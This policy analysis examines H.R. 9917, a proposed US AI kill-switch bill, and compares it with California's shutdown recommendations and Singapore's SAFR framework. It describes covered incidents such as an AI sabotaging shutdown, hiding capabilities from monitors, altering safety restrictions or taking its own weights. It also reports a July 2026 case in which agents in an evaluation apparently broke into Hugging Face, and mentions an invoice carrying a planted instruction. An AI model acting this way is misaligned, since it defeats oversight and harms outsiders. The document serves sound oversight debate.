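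The revenue test may initially exempt the newest and most capable models. If it applies to each model separately, a model released this year would be exempt because it earned nothing last year. Applying the test to all of a company's large models together would close this gap. The wording allows either reading, and DHS could clarify it when it updates the definitions.

Within 90 days, DHS would also have to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would have to consider milder measures when writing the rules, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency lists reduced computing and disabled capabilities among the things companies would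 have to be able to do, but the bill only requires DHS to consider them. The difference could be important for the paying agent, because if the provider disabled only the model's ability to call tools, the company using the agent could still have the model summarise invoices that a clerk pastes in.

DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds, all outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

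- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include altering safety restrictions and gaining access to its own model weights, the numbers that define the model, without authorisation.

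Only the second kind requires a minimum amount of harm. The fourth, read literally, could cover a €48,000 payment that the agent makes because a criminal planted an instruction in an invoice. Neither the developer nor the company intended that goal. DHS would probably not act on such a case, but the definition gives it a lot of discretion.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must then, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. DHS must verify this through an audit, inspection or other review, and report the incident to Congress.

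The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, violators face penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from a system that earns $500 million a year, but a company that earns $100 million a day might find the fine cheaper than a shutdown. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

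The bill is not law. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described AI legislation as an opportunity for Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, but also as an uphill battle. If the bill doesn't pass by then, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

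A presidential veto is a further obstacle, because President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. With 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives all in favour, an override would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches could win that many votes, but is less sure of this than of support for stricter controls on chip exports to China.

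### Would the bill have applied in July 2026?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill might not have covered that incident. One of the two models involved was still in internal testing, so OpenAI wasn't offering it to others and had earned no revenue from it. The break-in also began during a security evaluation, and the bill excludes structured testing. Anadolu Agency therefore describes the incident as a warning, but not necessarily one that would have triggered the law.

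DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production systems were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still pursuing the test's objective, and that the bill excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. Congress could avoid this dispute by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment. Companies could then still provoke dangerous behaviour there without risking a shutdown order.

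Even with that change, a DHS order would probably have come too late to protect Hugging Face. If the 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the company could have waited until 4 August to report the incident. The required audit might have been more useful, because an outside inspector might have found the overlooked saved version before OpenAI's staff did.

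### Leaving activation to companies, or giving it to a state

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would let companies decide when to activate the stop. His attempt to fast-track it failed in September 2026. Officials would have less opportunity to misuse a shutdown than under H.R. 9917. The approach works well when the company bears the loss, as the manufacturer does if its agent pays a criminal, but it protects outsiders less when stopping would cost the company more than continuing.

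In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order on AI. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a possible shutoff requirement. It also sped up two new laws on independent AI auditing, but it doesn't itself require a shutoff.

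The resulting recommendations go further than the order. In the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California called for companies to have independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and for the state to have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state could use this power when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, gives more detail about the orders and their review.

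| | H.R. 9917 | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When officials may act | After a covered incident has occurred | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Choice of measure | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive one that removes the threat |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 48 hours for critical safety incidents, instead of the present 15 days |
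| Proof that the stop works | DHS checks compliance after an order | Developers of large systems demonstrate it beforehand |
| Effect of a challenge | A request to DHS doesn't suspend the order; the company can also go to court | The order takes effect at once, but a developer can seek a temporary injunction |
| End of an order | No date or condition | When the imminent danger has passed |

California's version is better on most of these points. Officials could act before anyone dies, and a company would have to show before an emergency that its stop works. But "imminent" danger is harder to prove than an incident that has already happened, so much would depend on what evidence lawmakers require. The recommendations have no legal force, and the state won't have this power until a bill becomes law. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December.

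### Singapore's framework for single actions

Shutdown powers apply to whole systems, and shutting down a model that thousands of companies use would be a poor response to one suspicious payment of €48,000. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, has published a framework that applies to individual actions.

MAS published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on 3 July 2026 with financial institutions and technology companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) lists three subjects it covers: what an agent has authority to do, how an institution assesses a proposed action before execution, and what records the institution keeps for later review and remedy. According to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*, SAFR also addresses when human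 oversight should begin.

If a bank offered the supplier-payment agent as a service, the payment policy and approval rules described earlier would cover the first two subjects. The bank would also record who approved each payment and what facts were available at the time, so that it could later explain a mistake and compensate the customer.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) justifies real-time safeguards by saying that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice. This is a good argument for automated checks on routine actions, but it doesn't rule out human approval, because a gateway can hold a €48,000 payment for an hour however quickly the agent proposed it.

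SAFR is a proposal. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so a bank doesn't break any rule by ignoring it.

### Should officials be able to order a shutdown?

One argument for letting public officials order a shutdown is that a company may keep a dangerous system running longer than the public would want, even without acting in bad faith. The company loses revenue and angers customers if it shuts down a profitable model, but if the model stays on and causes damage, much of the harm may fall on outsiders. Officials can also combine reports from several companies and notice a pattern that none of them can see alone.

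Supporters add that companies may not be able to stop their systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that no law guarantees that the builders of the most powerful models can shut them down when something goes wrong. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If so, relying on voluntary measures is also risky.

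The fear that companies can't stop their systems is a reason to require them to build and test a way to do so. A power to order a stop adds most when a company can stop a system but refuses. In the July incident, OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged an early alert, but the company later shut the models down itself, so it didn't refuse. A government that hadn't seen the alert couldn't have corrected the staff's mistake. The evidence so far is therefore stronger for duties to build, test and report than for emergency orders. But waiting for a refusal before creating the power to issue such orders could be very harmful, because Congress can't pass a law within hours.

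A shutdown also stops useful work and can harm services that depend on the system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) says the bill raises concerns about business continuity. If the paying agent's model goes offline, suppliers may get paid late, and a hospital that depends on the same model could face worse problems.

For a wide range of incidents, the best response is something milder than a full shutdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full shutdown costs customers $50 million and removes all of the danger, while disabling tool calls costs $5 million and removes 90% of it. If the expected loss from leaving the system alone is *E* million dollars, disabling tool calls costs 5 + 0.1*E* million in total. This is cheaper than doing nothing when *E* is above about 5.6, and cheaper than a full shutdown when *E* is below 450.

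H.R. 9917 only partly reflects this. DHS must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. Congress should also require DHS to weigh the harm the order itself would cause. Businesses need their own fallback too, because the model could go offline for many reasons besides a government order. The manufacturer, for example, should keep a clerk who knows how to pay suppliers by hand.

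An official could order a shutdown after misreading an incident, or use an incident as a pretext to punish a company that has criticised the government. The bill's safeguards include the consultation, the report to Congress and the court, but most of them come after the shutdown, and the company's first appeal goes to the official who ordered it.

The list of possible orders creates another risk because it includes suspending accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the provider's terms of service. DHS could order this only after a covered incident, but the bill doesn't expressly require the suspended account to be connected to the incident. Congress could add that requirement and make orders expire after a few days unless a court extends them. California's proposals for injunctions and for ending an order once the danger has passed would also help. With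 these limits, the power seems worth having, though an administration opposed to AI regulation might never use it.

DHS and California could both claim the right to give orders, and a company might not know whom to obey. A company that stops its model when either one tells it to will usually satisfy both. It is harder to know who can permit a restart, so the laws should say whether every authority that ordered the stop has to agree.

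Congress hasn't settled how far states may go. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that keeps state laws that are more protective, and that Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. The original wording would threaten California's 48-hour reporting rule more clearly than the state's shutdown power, which isn't among those three subjects.

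A company must also be able to tell a real order from a forged one. Otherwise an attacker could use a convincing email to shut down a competitor or a defender's security tools. Officials and companies should agree in advance on named contacts and signed messages, and practise using them.

A provider can switch off its own servers, but it can't switch off a copy that somebody has downloaded or stolen. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. H.R. 9917 would cover few of these copies. It applies to companies that offer a system through an interface or hosted service, so a developer that only publishes its weights for download may be exempt. However, DHS must consider how companies release weights when it updates the bill's definitions.

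The power to order a shutdown would still work on models that customers can reach only through the provider, including the one behind the paying agent in most companies. But if criminals have a stolen copy, shutting down the official version could take the model away from people using it for defence while the attackers keep using theirs. Officials should find out where else a model is running before they order a shutdown. A shutdown order comes too late for models whose weights are already public, so any safety test has to come before release.
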